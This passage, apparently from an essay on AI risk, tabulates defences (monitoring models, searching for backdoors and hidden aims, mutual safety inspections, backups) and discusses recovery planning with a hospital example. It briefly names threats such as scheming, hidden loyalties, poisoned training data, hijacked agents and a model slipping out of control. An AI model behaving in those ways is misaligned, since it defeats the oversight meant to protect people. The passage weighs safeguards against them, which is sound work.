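| Monitoring models and their users | Misuse, hijacked agents, misalignment | Less privacy |
| Searching models for backdoors and hidden aims | Poisoned training data, hidden loyalties, scheming | Searchers may miss unfamiliar kinds |
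| Letting rivals check one another's safety tests | Racing, misalignment, mistrust between states | Inspectors might learn valuable secrets |
| Vaccines, software updates and offline backups | Biological and cyber attacks by people or AI | Expensive, and little help against a coup |

Barak would also share AI's economic benefits widely. This might prevent some of the anger and instability that start his story, though it would not stop a hacker or repair a misaligned model. The strong AI he wants for courts, legislatures and journalists would help more against a coup than vaccines and backups would.

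Preparations for recovery help even before anyone has established the cause. In the hospital example, offline patient records, spare medicines and staff who could work on paper would save lives whether the gang had planned the wider attack or lost control of the model.
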